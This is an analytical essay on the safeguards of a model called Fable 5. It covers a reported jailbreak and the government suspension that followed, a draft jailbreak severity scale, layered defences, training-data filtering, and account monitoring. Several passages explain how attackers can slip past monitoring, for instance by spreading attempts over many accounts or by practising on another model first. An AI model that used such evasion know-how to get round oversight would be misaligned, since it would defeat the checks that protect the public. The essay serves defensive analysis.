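Against some jailbreaks, the margin works like a fence ten metres back from a cliff, where a walker who climbs over is still ten metres from the edge. In June, Anthropic judged that every reported jailbreak of Fable had been minor in this sense, reaching only the margin or sometimes the ambiguous requests beyond it.

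But the fence is a good comparison only if a jailbreak shifts the classifier's rating of a request slightly. A thorough disguise can make a dangerous request look plainly harmless, and the classifier will then let it through however wide the margin is. Anthropic also decides where the margin ends and real danger begins. To check that a jailbreak was minor, outsiders need to see what it got the model to do and compare that with what other tools can do.

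### Nineteen days offline

Within days of the launch, US officials learned that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable's safeguards. CNAS also mentions researchers at several other companies. The Amazon report showed that Fable had identified several software flaws and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Officials called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to Zvi's weekly newsletter, *AI #173*, Amodei explained why he saw no need to shut the model down, and the officials felt he wasn't taking the matter seriously enough. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, the company received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. CNAS notes that the government had never used these powers to restrict an AI model.

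Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day, after nineteen days offline. Fable had been available to the public for three days before the shutdown.

In the same week, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator made a more conspicuous claim, posting screenshots and saying that Fable had provided useful information on hacking, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post didn't demonstrate a jailbreak of the safety systems, because a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and provide meaningful help. 0DIN blamed the post for the government's order, but Anthropic, CNAS and Zvi trace the order to Amazon's report.

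### Whether the bypass mattered

The directive didn't explain the government's concern in any detail. CNAS reports that the administration described the problem as a jailbreak found by a "highly credible trusted partner". The worry is understandable, because Anthropic had itself warned that the model could cause serious damage without safeguards, a competent company had got past them, and officials couldn't immediately tell how far the method reached.

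Anthropic objected the same day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes the flaws in the demonstration the company had seen as few, minor and already known. It argues that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't lead to the recall of a product available to hundreds of millions of people. If that were the standard, it adds, hardly any developer could release a new model.

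Anthropic then tested whether other models could do what Fable had done. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

This is good evidence about the outputs in the report but weaker evidence about the technique, which might have released more on harder material. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who had seen parts of the report, said the researchers used code with known flaws and code they had planted flaws in themselves. Tests on such code can show that Fable complied, but they are a poor way to tell whether it would also find the obscure flaws that only Mythos-class models can find.

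Moussouris thought the government had mistaken normal work for an attack. In a passage quoted on the programmer Willison's blog (2026), she argued that security teams make defensive requests like these every day, and that developers couldn't remove the model's ability to handle them without making it worse at fixing bugs. Zvi agreed and thought Anthropic could comply only by giving up on blocking similar requests or by removing much of Fable's ability to write code.

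The Center for AI Safety argued the government's side. Anthropic had decided that the model was too dangerous to release without safeguards, so only the safeguards made the release acceptable. If people can easily get past them, the public effectively has the model that Anthropic refused to release. The objection is sound, but its strength depends on how easily people can get past the safeguards. Amazon's report doesn't show that anyone could easily reach the dangerous skills. UK AISI's progress comes closer to showing that, and Anthropic knew about it before the launch.

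The dispute was partly about which kind of barrier Anthropic had promised. The launch announcement describes something like a lock, with the goal of making the remaining jailbreaks slow and costly enough for Anthropic to detect them before anyone uses them at scale. Judging a lock requires knowing how long Amazon's researchers needed and whether Anthropic noticed them at work, but Anthropic's accounts of the episode include neither. Officials reacted as if a sandbox had failed, and the three-week loss of access to Fable 5 was severe even by that standard. Attackers escape from browser sandboxes several times a year, and Google repairs Chrome without withdrawing it.

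### What the repair changed

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier for the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks that technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Anthropic says that in the rest, the model may provide some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

The repair that Zvi had called impossible took less than three weeks. He was partly right about the drawbacks, however. The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, as one would expect if the technique consisted of ordinary defensive requests. Anthropic didn't publish the size of the increase, so customers can't weigh it against the benefit.

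The gain from the repair may have been small. Fable passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which was one of the models that could find the same flaws, so someone who wanted exactly what Amazon's researchers obtained could still get it from Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model. The repair is more useful if the same technique would have worked on harder problems, because it then keeps people from using Fable's better skills through that technique.

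The 99 percent figure also applies only to "the specific technique" in the report. In the rapid-response experiments described earlier, retraining was much less effective against altered attacks than against familiar ones, and a similar difference seems likely here. The capabilities of the model's core did not change between June and July.

CAISI tested the old safeguards and the new ones, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found both "extraordinarily strong". This doesn't establish that CAISI confirmed the 99 percent figure, although Resilient Cyber reads it that way. Anthropic's sentence also leaves out how long the testers worked and what they tried, so nobody could turn the verdict into a rating. The verdict is still reassuring, since CAISI belongs to the same government that had ordered the restrictions.

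### A draft scale for jailbreaks

In June, companies and officials had no agreed way to tell a serious jailbreak from a trivial one. Anthropic responded with a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, written with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Its levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

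Assessors give a jailbreak points on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for help that matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts.
- **Breadth** is the number of different attack tasks the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill somebody needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
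- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public one gets full marks, and one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter keeps secret gets none.

The total points determine an initial level. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safe behaviour across many kinds of attack is CJS-4. An explanation of a common website attack, of the sort found in any tutorial, is CJS-0.

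Assessors may raise the initial level but not lower it. They might raise it, for instance, if a narrow jailbreak has revealed a severe and previously unknown flaw in widely used software, or if the developer has no quick way to fix the weakness.

Capability gain matters more than the other axes, because a score of zero there ends the assessment at CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. IBM's *What is Log4Shell?* reports that an estimated 10 percent of digital assets were vulnerable. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that December, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been very large. If a jailbroken model finds it today, the gain is zero, because every scanner already detects it.

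By this rule, Amazon's technique would probably start at CJS-0. Anthropic had found that weaker models could do everything in the report, so there was no capability gain, and the other three axes wouldn't matter unless the assessors chose to raise the level. An official who suspected that the technique could do more than the report showed would give it some points for capability gain and arrive at a different level. The scale doesn't settle that disagreement, but it does show that the technique needs to be tested on problems that weaker models can't solve.

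Jailbreaks are scored against other available tools, and open models are only months behind the best hosted ones in hacking, so a jailbreak that scores high in January may score much lower by August even if nobody fixes it. This scoring makes sense for deciding what to repair first. It is less reassuring as a measure of public safety, because each developer's leaks lower the scores of other developers' leaks, and the total harm can grow while every new jailbreak scores low.

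### Comparison with software severity scores

The idea for the scale comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Log4Shell scores 10. That score isn't directly comparable to a CJS level, because CVSS rates the flaw while CJS rates the help that a jailbreak gives somebody. Log4Shell is as dangerous as ever to an unpatched server, even though a chatbot that points out the flaw no longer provides any extra help.

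More work also went into CVSS. *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains how CVSS's designers sorted about 15 million combinations of ratings into 270 groups. They asked experts to compare the groups, used the answers to rank the groups from least to most severe, and then asked experts where the boundaries between severity bands should fall. In the resulting bands, scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high and scores of 9.0 or above are critical.

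The draft jailbreak scale adds points, which can put very different jailbreaks on the same level. A jailbreak that gives expert-level help with a single software flaw, but is hard to use and secret, would score 4 + 0 + 1 + 0. One that gives slight help with several tasks and is moderately easy to use and find would score 1 + 2 + 1 + 1. Both total 5 points, although most people would worry more about the first if the flaw were in the software that runs hospitals. Anthropic's rule that assessors may raise a level is meant for such cases, but the level then depends on the assessors' judgement instead of the points.

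Security teams have also learned that a severity score is a poor guide to what to fix first. Resilient Cyber cites research in which choosing flaws by CVSS score alone worked no better than choosing them at random, because the score doesn't reflect whether anyone is likely to exploit the flaw. A newer system, EPSS, estimates how likely someone is to exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. The US government's cybersecurity agency has replaced CVSS-based deadlines with SSVC, a decision method that accounts for what attackers are doing and how exposed a system is.

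The jailbreak scale avoids some of this trouble because ease of weaponization and discoverability both affect how soon an attack might come. But it leaves out where the model is deployed. As Resilient Cyber points out, the same jailbreak is a much bigger problem in a model that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot.

CNAS proposed its own four axes a few days before Anthropic published its scale, and they overlap only in part:

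| What the assessor asks | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| **How dangerous is the help?** | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| **How many kinds of request does it work on?** | Breadth | Universality |
| **Does it survive long tasks with many steps?** | No separate axis | Depth |
| **How much effort does an attack take?** | Ease of weaponization | Partly under diffusion |
| **How many people can get hold of it?** | Discoverability | Diffusion |

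A scale for rating jailbreaks should have a separate axis for depth, meaning how long a task the jailbreak allows. UK AISI took hours to jailbreak Fable for single answers and days to jailbreak it for longer work, which is closer to what a real intrusion requires. A scale that ignores this difference could give both jailbreaks the same level.

CNAS also wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to run a permanent process for handling jailbreak reports. They would reproduce each jailbreak, test it on other companies' models, and base the response on the result. Responses could range from a repair to identity checks to cutting off public access. Resilient Cyber would like an independent standards body to be responsible for the scale, because people would hardly trust software companies to score their own flaws. Both proposals address the main weakness in June, which was that the company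 with the most to lose from a bad result ran the tests that everyone quoted.

### Loosening and tightening after July

Anthropic launched Fable with almost all biology questions blocked, including ordinary ones about symptoms and lab results. It had considered holding the model back until the classifier improved, and estimated that this would delay access for everyone by weeks or months. On 7 August, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier that reduced biology fallbacks by about 85 percent in its tests.

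To achieve this, researchers rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe the harmless uses in much more detail, asked internal and external experts to comment, and retrained the classifier to match. Fable still falls back for virology, toxicology and molecular design, so it remains unsuitable for professional drug development. Some of those fallbacks are hard to avoid because a request about drug research can look much like a request about a poison. For example, the blood pressure drug captopril came from work on components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

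The number of dangerous requests that the new classifier misses matters just as much as the 85 percent cut, because letting everything through would easily achieve that cut. Anthropic checked that the classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but gave no miss rate or new red-teaming hours. The update is clearly better for patients and students, but we don't know whether it weakened the safeguard against a determined attacker.

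Anthropic reported that it had widened the safety margin again for the next version, Fable 5.1, because the model was better at hacking, yet the classifiers produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch. Both can be true if the classifiers have become better at recognising harmless work, or if the company no longer intends to block some of what it blocked before. Fable 5's own classifiers became stricter after the June repair, so customers can't tell from a comparison with the launch version whether 5.1 was more or less restrictive than the model they had been using since July. Fable 5.1's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5.

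Anthropic added that it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1. If "critical" means the same as on the draft scale, this does not rule out jailbreaks at the level below, which the scale calls "high". A buyer has reason to ask about those too.

By the end of November, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as writing that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause had already delayed some launches.

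News reports tended to conflate the pause on releases with a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, which Amodei announced in the same essay. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, explains that the training delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and that no particular incident had prompted it. The pause on releases, by contrast, concerns wrapper safeguards and has no fixed length, ending when the classifiers are good enough.

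Anthropic can hold this view and still defend the June release, since a stronger model gives attackers more reason to persist and makes each success more harmful. The pause also partly answers the Center for AI Safety's objection, because a company that relies on safeguards to justify a release should hold it back when the safeguards fall short. But the passage Johnson quotes contains no figure for the required standard, such as a minimum number of expert hours or a maximum miss rate. Without one, outsiders can't check how far short the classifiers fell, or whether they have improved when the next model goes on sale.

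## Choosing layers that fail separately

A developer whose classifiers fall short can improve them or add other safeguards. Additional layers help most when each one takes a different attack to get past. Browser makers have relied on layers for longer than AI companies have, and Google publishes what it pays people for breaking each one.

### Why a browser attack takes several flaws

Chrome's renderer has to process pictures, fonts and programs from strangers. This takes a lot of complicated code, and the designers expect attackers to find flaws in it, so they confine the renderer tightly enough that an attacker usually needs a second flaw, in different code, to reach the user's files.

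At a 2012 contest, Google paid $60,000 to a hacker known as Pinkie Pie for an attack on Chrome that used two flaws. According to the Chromium Blog's *Pwnium 2* (2012), one gave control of the renderer, and the other was in the channel that carries the renderer's requests to the rest of the browser.

Charrier and colleagues found that several exploit chains from 2025 needed three or more flaws because vendors had blocked simpler attacks. Other attackers settled for less access and needed only one flaw. On Samsung phones, for example, a built-in service scanned the owner's pictures without a sandbox around the code that read them. One flaw in that code exposed every photo and video on the phone, which may be all a spy wants, though it didn't give the attackers control of the whole phone.

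The Samsung service broke the Rule of 2, a guideline from Chrome's engineers. It says code should do at most two of three things: handle input from strangers, use a language that allows memory mistakes, and run with high privileges. If code does all three, a single memory mistake can give an attacker those privileges.

A chain also fails if defenders remove any link it needs. In late 2025, Google obtained an attack on SonicWall's remote-access devices that ended with a zero-day. To reach the zero-day from outside, the attack first exploited an older flaw that SonicWall had fixed in March 2024. Customers who had installed that fix were therefore safe from this chain, even though the zero-day had no fix yet.

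### The price of each link

Google's rewards for Chrome flaws depend on where the flaw is and how far the researcher can exploit it. The table compares the maximum rewards in the early 2025 version of Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* with those Gangwar (2026) reported in *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs*. A "controlled write" lets an attacker put chosen data into the program's memory, which is often a step towards running code.

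| Where the flaw is | Working exploit, early 2025 | Controlled write, early 2025 | Controlled write, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Renderer** | $55,000 | $50,000 | $8,000 |
| **Graphics or network process** | $85,000 | $70,000 | $20,000 |
| **Main browser process, outside the sandbox** | $250,000 | $90,000 | $20,000 |

Under the 2025 rules, Google paid for the renderer exploit on top of the escape, so a complete chain could earn $305,000, with more than four-fifths of that for the escape. *Researcher scores $250,000 for Chrome bug* (Cimpanu, 2025) reports that one researcher received the full $250,000 for an escape alone.

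In spring 2026, after a surge of AI-assisted reports, Google cut the base reward for a memory flaw to $500. It still offered up to $250,000 for a complete chain, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*. In October it raised the base to $2,000. Even at the October maximums, a controlled write in the renderer and another outside it would earn $28,000 together, about a ninth of the reward for a complete chain. Google now pays relatively little for single flaws and mostly rewards proof that somebody can combine them.

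These prices are only a rough guide to an attacker's costs, because Google pays less for flaws that its own tools would have found anyway. The XBOW chain of August 2026, which used three flaws, earned $250,000. 中央社's *XBOW因發現影響十億使用者的漏洞而獲獎* (2026), a company press release carried by Taiwan's Central News Agency, puts the computing cost at about $40,000 and the time taken at six days with one researcher. Dolan-Gavitt estimates that a chain like this used to take a team of four six to nine months. XBOW sells automated attack testing and benefits from appearing fast, but Google's engineers did reproduce the exploit.

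Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude could exploit a browser flaw only in a test environment with some of the browser's protections removed, and that it was not yet writing full exploit chains. In August, Chrome's layers still made the attack harder, but they delayed a well-equipped attacker by days instead of months.

The number of flaws in a chain is a poor measure of its difficulty. Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* describes a security team's five-flaw chain, which took three months of part-time work with AI tools. It earned $117,000 but reached only Chrome's graphics process, while XBOW got further with three.

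Attackers can also practise on each part of Chrome separately, which reduces the value of having several parts. A thief facing three padlocks, each with 100 possible combinations, needs at most 300 tries if he can see each one open. It could take a million if he learned only whether all three were right. An AI developer keeps more of the benefit of having several layers if a blocked user can't tell which layer blocked the request.

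### When layers share a part

A web page can use the computer's graphics chip only indirectly. The renderer sends drawing commands to Chrome's graphics process, which passes them to the driver, software that usually comes from the chip maker. The driver has to accept commands that come from untrusted web pages, and part of it runs with the operating system's privileges. A flaw there can therefore connect the most confined part of the system to the most trusted part, even if everything in between is well separated. Several of the browser escapes in 2025 went through graphics software.

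The same boundary can also be weaker on some devices. Google's 2025 rules counted taking over the graphics process on Android as a sandbox escape, because Android had no sandbox around that process. Firefox's developers have been working on a similar problem, and Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) announced a separate, sandboxed graphics process for every operating system that year.

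Shared parts can also link products that look independent. Google says that Chrome depends on more than 2,300 outside components, many of which other products use too. Chrome and Microsoft's Edge are both built on Chromium, so a company that opens suspicious links in both doesn't have two independent checks. The escape that earned $250,000 in 2025 required fixes in Edge, Opera, Vivaldi and Brave as well as Chrome.

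### The arithmetic of a common cause

Suppose three layers each miss 5 percent of attacks. If the misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a given attack is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0125 percent (one attack in 8,000).

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's misses come from a weakness that defeats all three layers at once (a common-cause failure). This weakness lets through 0.5 percent of attacks (0.1 × 0.05). Each layer's other misses, 4.5 percent of attacks, are still independent, so all three layers miss the same attack in only about 0.009 percent of cases (0.045³). In total, about 0.51 percent of attacks get through, about 41 times as many as before.

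Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model, where beta is the share of failures with a common cause. They use it for equipment such as backup pumps. It also gives the effect of changing the number of layers or how much they share:

| Number of layers | Share of misses with a common cause | Attacks that get past all layers |
|---|---|---|
| **Three** | None | 0.0125% |
| **Three** | 10% | 0.51% |
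| **Four** | 10% | 0.50% |
| **Three** | 5% | 0.26% |
| **Two** | 1% | 0.30% |

A fourth layer with the same weakness as the first three adds almost no protection. Two layers that share 1 percent of their misses protect better than four that share 10 percent.

The model assumes that all layers have the same miss rate, that their other misses are independent, and that a common cause always defeats every layer, never just two. It also treats attacks as random, an assumption that fits pump failures better than human attackers. An attacker who finds the common weakness will keep using it, and nearly every attack will then succeed until the developer repairs it. The 0.51 percent is best read as the chance that a new attack idea works. If 200 ideas each had that chance independently, the chance of at least one success would be about 64 percent, compared with 2.5 percent for independent layers.

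The 10 percent share is only an illustration, so a developer would need to measure the real one. One way is to run the same 10,000 attacks against each layer with the others switched off. If two layers each miss 500 attacks, about 25 attacks should get past both by chance. About 70 getting past both would be consistent with a common cause behind a tenth of each layer's misses. Testers would have to repeat this as attackers' methods change.

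### Which AI layers share a weakness

Two classifiers from one developer may be versions of the same language model, trained on the same examples. If those examples came from one constitution, neither classifier was trained on topics the constitution omits. Refusal training and a probe both depend on the protected model's weights, so a change to those weights may weaken both. Ordinary software connects the layers, and a bug in it can make a correct verdict useless. One such bug sent users extra text after Anthropic's classifier had flagged an answer.

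Anthropic's 2026 classifier study offers some evidence on which combinations help. It compared two external classifiers, which read the text of a conversation, with a probe on the protected model's internal activity. All three were trained on largely the same examples. They were tested on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not used in training, with each detector set to refuse one ordinary conversation in a thousand.

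The probe combined with the better external classifier let through the fewest attacks. Combining the two external classifiers helped only modestly. The better classifier's scores also agreed more closely with the other external classifier's than with the probe's. Adding a different view of the conversation therefore seems to help more than adding another model that reads the same text, even when the training examples are the same.

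This is useful evidence, but it doesn't give a value for beta. The researchers measured agreement across all the attempts, while the joint miss rate depends on the few that get past both detectors. They also chose each pair's weighting on the same data they used for the test, which inflates the results somewhat. This probably matters little, since equal weights worked almost as well for the best pair. A bigger limitation is that the red-teamers' attacks were recorded beforehand, so none were designed to beat the combination.

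How a developer connects two classifiers matters as much as how different they are. In Anthropic's final design, an attack that the probe scores as harmless never reaches the external classifier. Suppose two independent classifiers each miss 5 percent of attacks. If either can block an exchange, together they miss 0.25 percent. If an exchange is blocked only when both flag it, they miss 9.75 percent (1 − 0.95²), more than either misses alone.

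Anthropic reduces this problem by having the probe forward far more exchanges for a second check than the system finally blocks, and this did well in tests. But a buyer told that a product has two classifiers should still ask whether each can block an answer by itself.

### Comparing four additions

The expected loss from misuse depends on how many users are attackers, how often their attacks succeed and how much damage each success does. Layers that act on different factors are less likely to share a weakness.

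| Addition | What it improves | Main cost | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A classifier of a different kind** | Fewer attacks succeed | Retraining for new models, and more false alarms | Topics that no classifier learned about |
| **Vetted access** | Fewer attackers reach the dangerous skill | Identity checks, and honest people who don't qualify | A stolen or dishonest approved account |
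| **Fallback to a weaker model** | False alarms do less harm, so the classifier can be stricter | Weaker answers for some honest customers | Any attack that the classifier misses |
| **Filtered training data** | The model has less dangerous knowledge to give | An early decision that is expensive to reverse | Documents that the attacker supplies |

A probe takes little compute to run, but only someone with access to the model's internal activity can add one, so a business that rents a model has to rely on the developer to do it. Anthropic's probe raised more false alarms on scientific questions, so false alarms would affect scientists more than other customers.

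Vetted access means a developer checks who customers are and what they need before offering them a dangerous capability. A clever prompt doesn't help someone whose account lacks permission, so this layer should share few weaknesses with a classifier. In spring 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI limited access to Claude Mythos and GPT-5.4-Cyber to prevent abuse. SecurityWeek pointed out that widely available tools had still produced a surge in vulnerability reports. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) also describes the model used in XBOW's chain as public. Vetting users of the strongest model can't stop people from doing harm with a slightly weaker public one.

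Vetting often replaces a layer instead of adding one, because approved customers get looser classifiers. Suppose, as an invented example, that vetting keeps out 99 percent of attackers and classifiers stop 95 percent of attacks. If an approved customer still faces the classifiers, 0.05 percent of the original threat remains (0.01 × 0.05). If approval switches the classifiers off, 1 percent remains, 20 times as much.

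A security engineer who needs to write exploits can't work with every classifier on, so developers have to loosen some safeguards. They can limit the risk by doing this one field at a time, as Anthropic planned for life scientists, and by still blocking uses that no customer needs, such as ransomware. They also have to decide what counts as a good reason for access. A bank's security team can easily show who it works for, but an independent researcher may do equally valuable work without an employer to vouch for it.

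Fallback lets the developer block more, though it adds no detection. Anthropic's weapons classifiers refused about one exchange in 2,000 in the 2026 study, whereas up to one Fable 5 session in 20 switched to a weaker model. These figures cover different topics, and a session may contain many exchanges, but customers would probably not have accepted refusals in one session out of 20. Fallback gave little protection in the Fable episode because the weaker model could find the same flaws.

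### Taking the material out of training

Classifiers, vetting and fallback all leave the dangerous ability in the model. Filtering the training data changes the model itself, so it isn't a wrapper safeguard. If it works, an attacker who uses a jailbreak or a stolen account reaches a model that never learned the dangerous material.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They wanted models that knew little about biology relevant to weapons but were otherwise normal, so they needed a way to search hundreds of billions of words of training text without running every document through a classifier that uses a lot of compute.

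A language model first extracted key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on sensitive biology. Software then searched the training data for these terms. Almost 92 percent of the documents in the main training phase contained fewer than two of them and were kept without further checks. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, could then be used to identify which of the remaining documents to remove. A paper on hospital hygiene, for instance, might mention pathogens several times and still be harmless.

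The researchers tried two filters. The strong filter removed every document with two or more of the terms, without using the classifier. This removed about 8 percent of the main training data and 9 percent of the data for a shorter final phase. The weak filter treated the main data the same way but used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed only 5 percent. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training.

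O'Brien and colleagues then tried to train the knowledge back into the filtered models. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. By comparison, the refusal training of a small Llama model collapsed after six updates in the experiments described earlier.

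This makes filtering especially attractive for models that anyone can download, because users can switch off every other layer. But 300 million tokens is tiny compared with the 550 billion used in the original training. A well-funded attacker could collect more text and train for longer, though this would take far more work than removing refusals.

The models were also small and not very knowledgeable to begin with. The researchers stopped training once their models could score 50 percent on a multiple-choice biology test, where guessing gives 25 percent. The test covers harmless knowledge related to dangerous work, so it is only a proxy for the ability to do harm. The experiment also can't rule out that a much larger model would be better at working out missing facts from the biology that remains.

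Filtering training data probably suits some dangers better than others. Few honest customers need detailed knowledge of how to make a virus spread more easily, and a developer could offer a separate model to those who do. Hacking is harder to filter out, because a model needs much the same knowledge to fix security flaws. Filtering also happens before training, so a developer who removes too much can't fix the mistake as easily as they could adjust a classifier's threshold.

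The clearest weakness was that filtered models could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it, for example through a search tool. Circuit breaking, a form of extra training that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, helped with this. None of the tested defences withstood attacks that combined further training with supplied documents.

On a hosted service, an input classifier that reads attached files and search results, as Fable's does, can cover much of this gap. An attacker would then have to find the dangerous material elsewhere and get it past the classifier before the model could help with it. These two layers should share few weaknesses, as long as the developer doesn't build both from the same incomplete list of topics.

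## Setting up monitoring and response

Some attacks will get past every layer, so a developer also needs to notice them and step in. Similarly, the owner of a safe needs to notice a burglar and get somebody there before the burglar can open the safe and leave.

### Time left after the first alarm

The security writer Winn Schwartau expressed the rule as P > D + R, where P is how long the protection lasts, D is how long it takes to detect an attack, and R is how long it takes to react. In his example, a jeweller's alarm goes off within a second and the police arrive two minutes later, so D + R is 121 seconds. If the window gives no protection, thieves have about two minutes to steal what they can. Glass that held for three minutes would satisfy the rule.

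This formula works only if the alarm goes off near the start of the attack. Aragon (2013), in *Physical Protection System Design*, a set of slides on guarding nuclear material, gives a more careful rule, that guards must respond in less time than the intruder still needs after the first detection. If the only alarm on a 30-minute safe goes off when the door opens, the 30 minutes are wasted. The critical detection point is Aragon's term for the last point on the intruder's route where an alarm still leaves the guards enough time to respond.

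In a hypothetical AI case, an attacker spends seven hours finding a jailbreak and then needs 72 hours of work with the model. A monitoring system flags the account after two hours, a reviewer reads the flag 14 hours later, and suspending the account takes another hour. The attacker needed 77 more hours when the flag was raised, so the 15-hour response stops the attack with 62 hours of work left. If the first flag came in the last 15 hours of the project, the response would be too late.

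### Four hundred blocked attempts

The most obvious alarm is a blocked request. Suppose each blocked attempt has a 1 percent chance, independent of the others, of prompting a person to review the account. The chance that n attempts trigger no review is then 0.99^n, which is about 50 percent for 69 attempts and 1.8 percent for 400. Four hundred attempts is realistic, since some jailbreaks rely on sending hundreds of slight variations of one request, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*.

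The 1.8 percent figure depends heavily on each attempt having an independent chance of review. If one attacker in ten writes in a way that the review system never selects, and the others face a 1 percent chance of review per attempt, the chance that a random attacker makes 400 attempts unreviewed is about 12 percent (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.018). Further attempts hardly reduce this chance, because most of the attackers still unreviewed are those the system never selects.

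An attacker may also spread the attempts across many accounts. With four attempts from each of 100 accounts, the chance that no account gets a review is still 1.8 percent. But the developer would review only about four of the accounts on average, and each reviewer would see four odd requests instead of 400. Unless someone connects the accounts, the attacker loses about four and can keep using the rest.

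An attacker who practises on another model may need only ten attempts on the guarded one, and would then have a 90 percent chance of escaping review. Reviewers can also reach the wrong conclusion. If they recognise half of the real attacks they see, there is a 13 percent chance that all 400 attempts in a series go undetected.

Reviewing more requests would help, but reviewers are expensive. A service that blocks a million requests a day, nearly all of them harmless, would have 10,000 to review at 1 percent. At five minutes each, that would keep more than 100 people busy full time. Classifiers that block fewer harmless requests would help reviewers as well as customers. Anthropic expects Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards to trigger about 60 percent less often per coding session than Fable 5's did. If total blocks fell that much, the same reviewers could check 2.5 percent of them, and an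 attacker's chance of escaping review would drop to 1.8 percent after about 160 attempts. But part of Anthropic's reduction comes from allowing Fable 5.1 to look for software flaws, and those requests no longer set off an alarm.

### What to record, and for how long

A useful record contains the request, the answer, the classifiers' scores, the account and the time. The scores alone aren't enough, because an attack that got past the classifier has a harmless-looking score, and the developer can find it later only by running a better classifier on the stored text.

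Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its most capable models gives it that chance. By default, nobody at the company can read the stored conversations. When an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and they can't alter the access log. Anthropic deletes conversations after 30 days, except for flagged material and anything the law requires it to keep. For Fable 5.2, which came out in November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* gives the period as "at least 30 days".

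Thirty days of records is enough to connect a few weeks of probing, but some projects last longer. If an attacker spreads a six-month project evenly over time, the developer never has more than about a sixth of it on file, unless an early part is flagged and the developer keeps it.

The rule also has drawbacks. A bank that sends client files to a model has to account for every company that stores them, and a month of stored conversations is itself worth stealing. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that businesses found it hard to use the models with sensitive information. Anthropic conceded in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers".

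Anthropic and OpenAI have both designed systems that look for patterns across conversations without giving company staff the text. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes its system, which more than 100 customers helped shape. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a similar system called Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's system with the 30-day rule.

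| Arrangement | Who holds the text | Who can read flagged text | Does it search for patterns over time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's default** | Anthropic or a cloud provider | Approved Anthropic reviewers | Yes |
| **Anthropic's customer-controlled storage** | The customer | The customer's staff, by default | Yes, over a rolling period |
| **Anthropic's temporary zero retention** | The customer, if anyone | The customer, if it kept a copy | No, but real-time classifiers still run |
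| **OpenAI's Private Safety Processing** | The customer, or OpenAI without the keys to decrypt it | The customer | Yes |

In Anthropic's customer-controlled system, alerts go directly to the customer. This is useful when the customer is, say, a bank with a stolen password or a dishonest employee, because the bank also wants to stop the misuse. It works badly if the customer is a front for the attacker, because the attacker then receives the warning. OpenAI's system sends OpenAI the category and severity of each alert, which may be enough for it to cut off a customer whose text it can't read.

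Both systems also make it harder to learn from an attack. A developer that can't see a new jailbreak can't train a classifier on it unless the customer shares the text. OpenAI invites customers to do this when they appeal a decision or help with an investigation.

As of November, Anthropic was still phasing in its system, so anyone judging Fable's monitoring needs to know which arrangement applies to the traffic in question. OpenAI planned to begin its rollout in September. OpenAI reserves the right in its developer documentation to make particular models ineligible for zero retention.

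### From an alert to a tested repair

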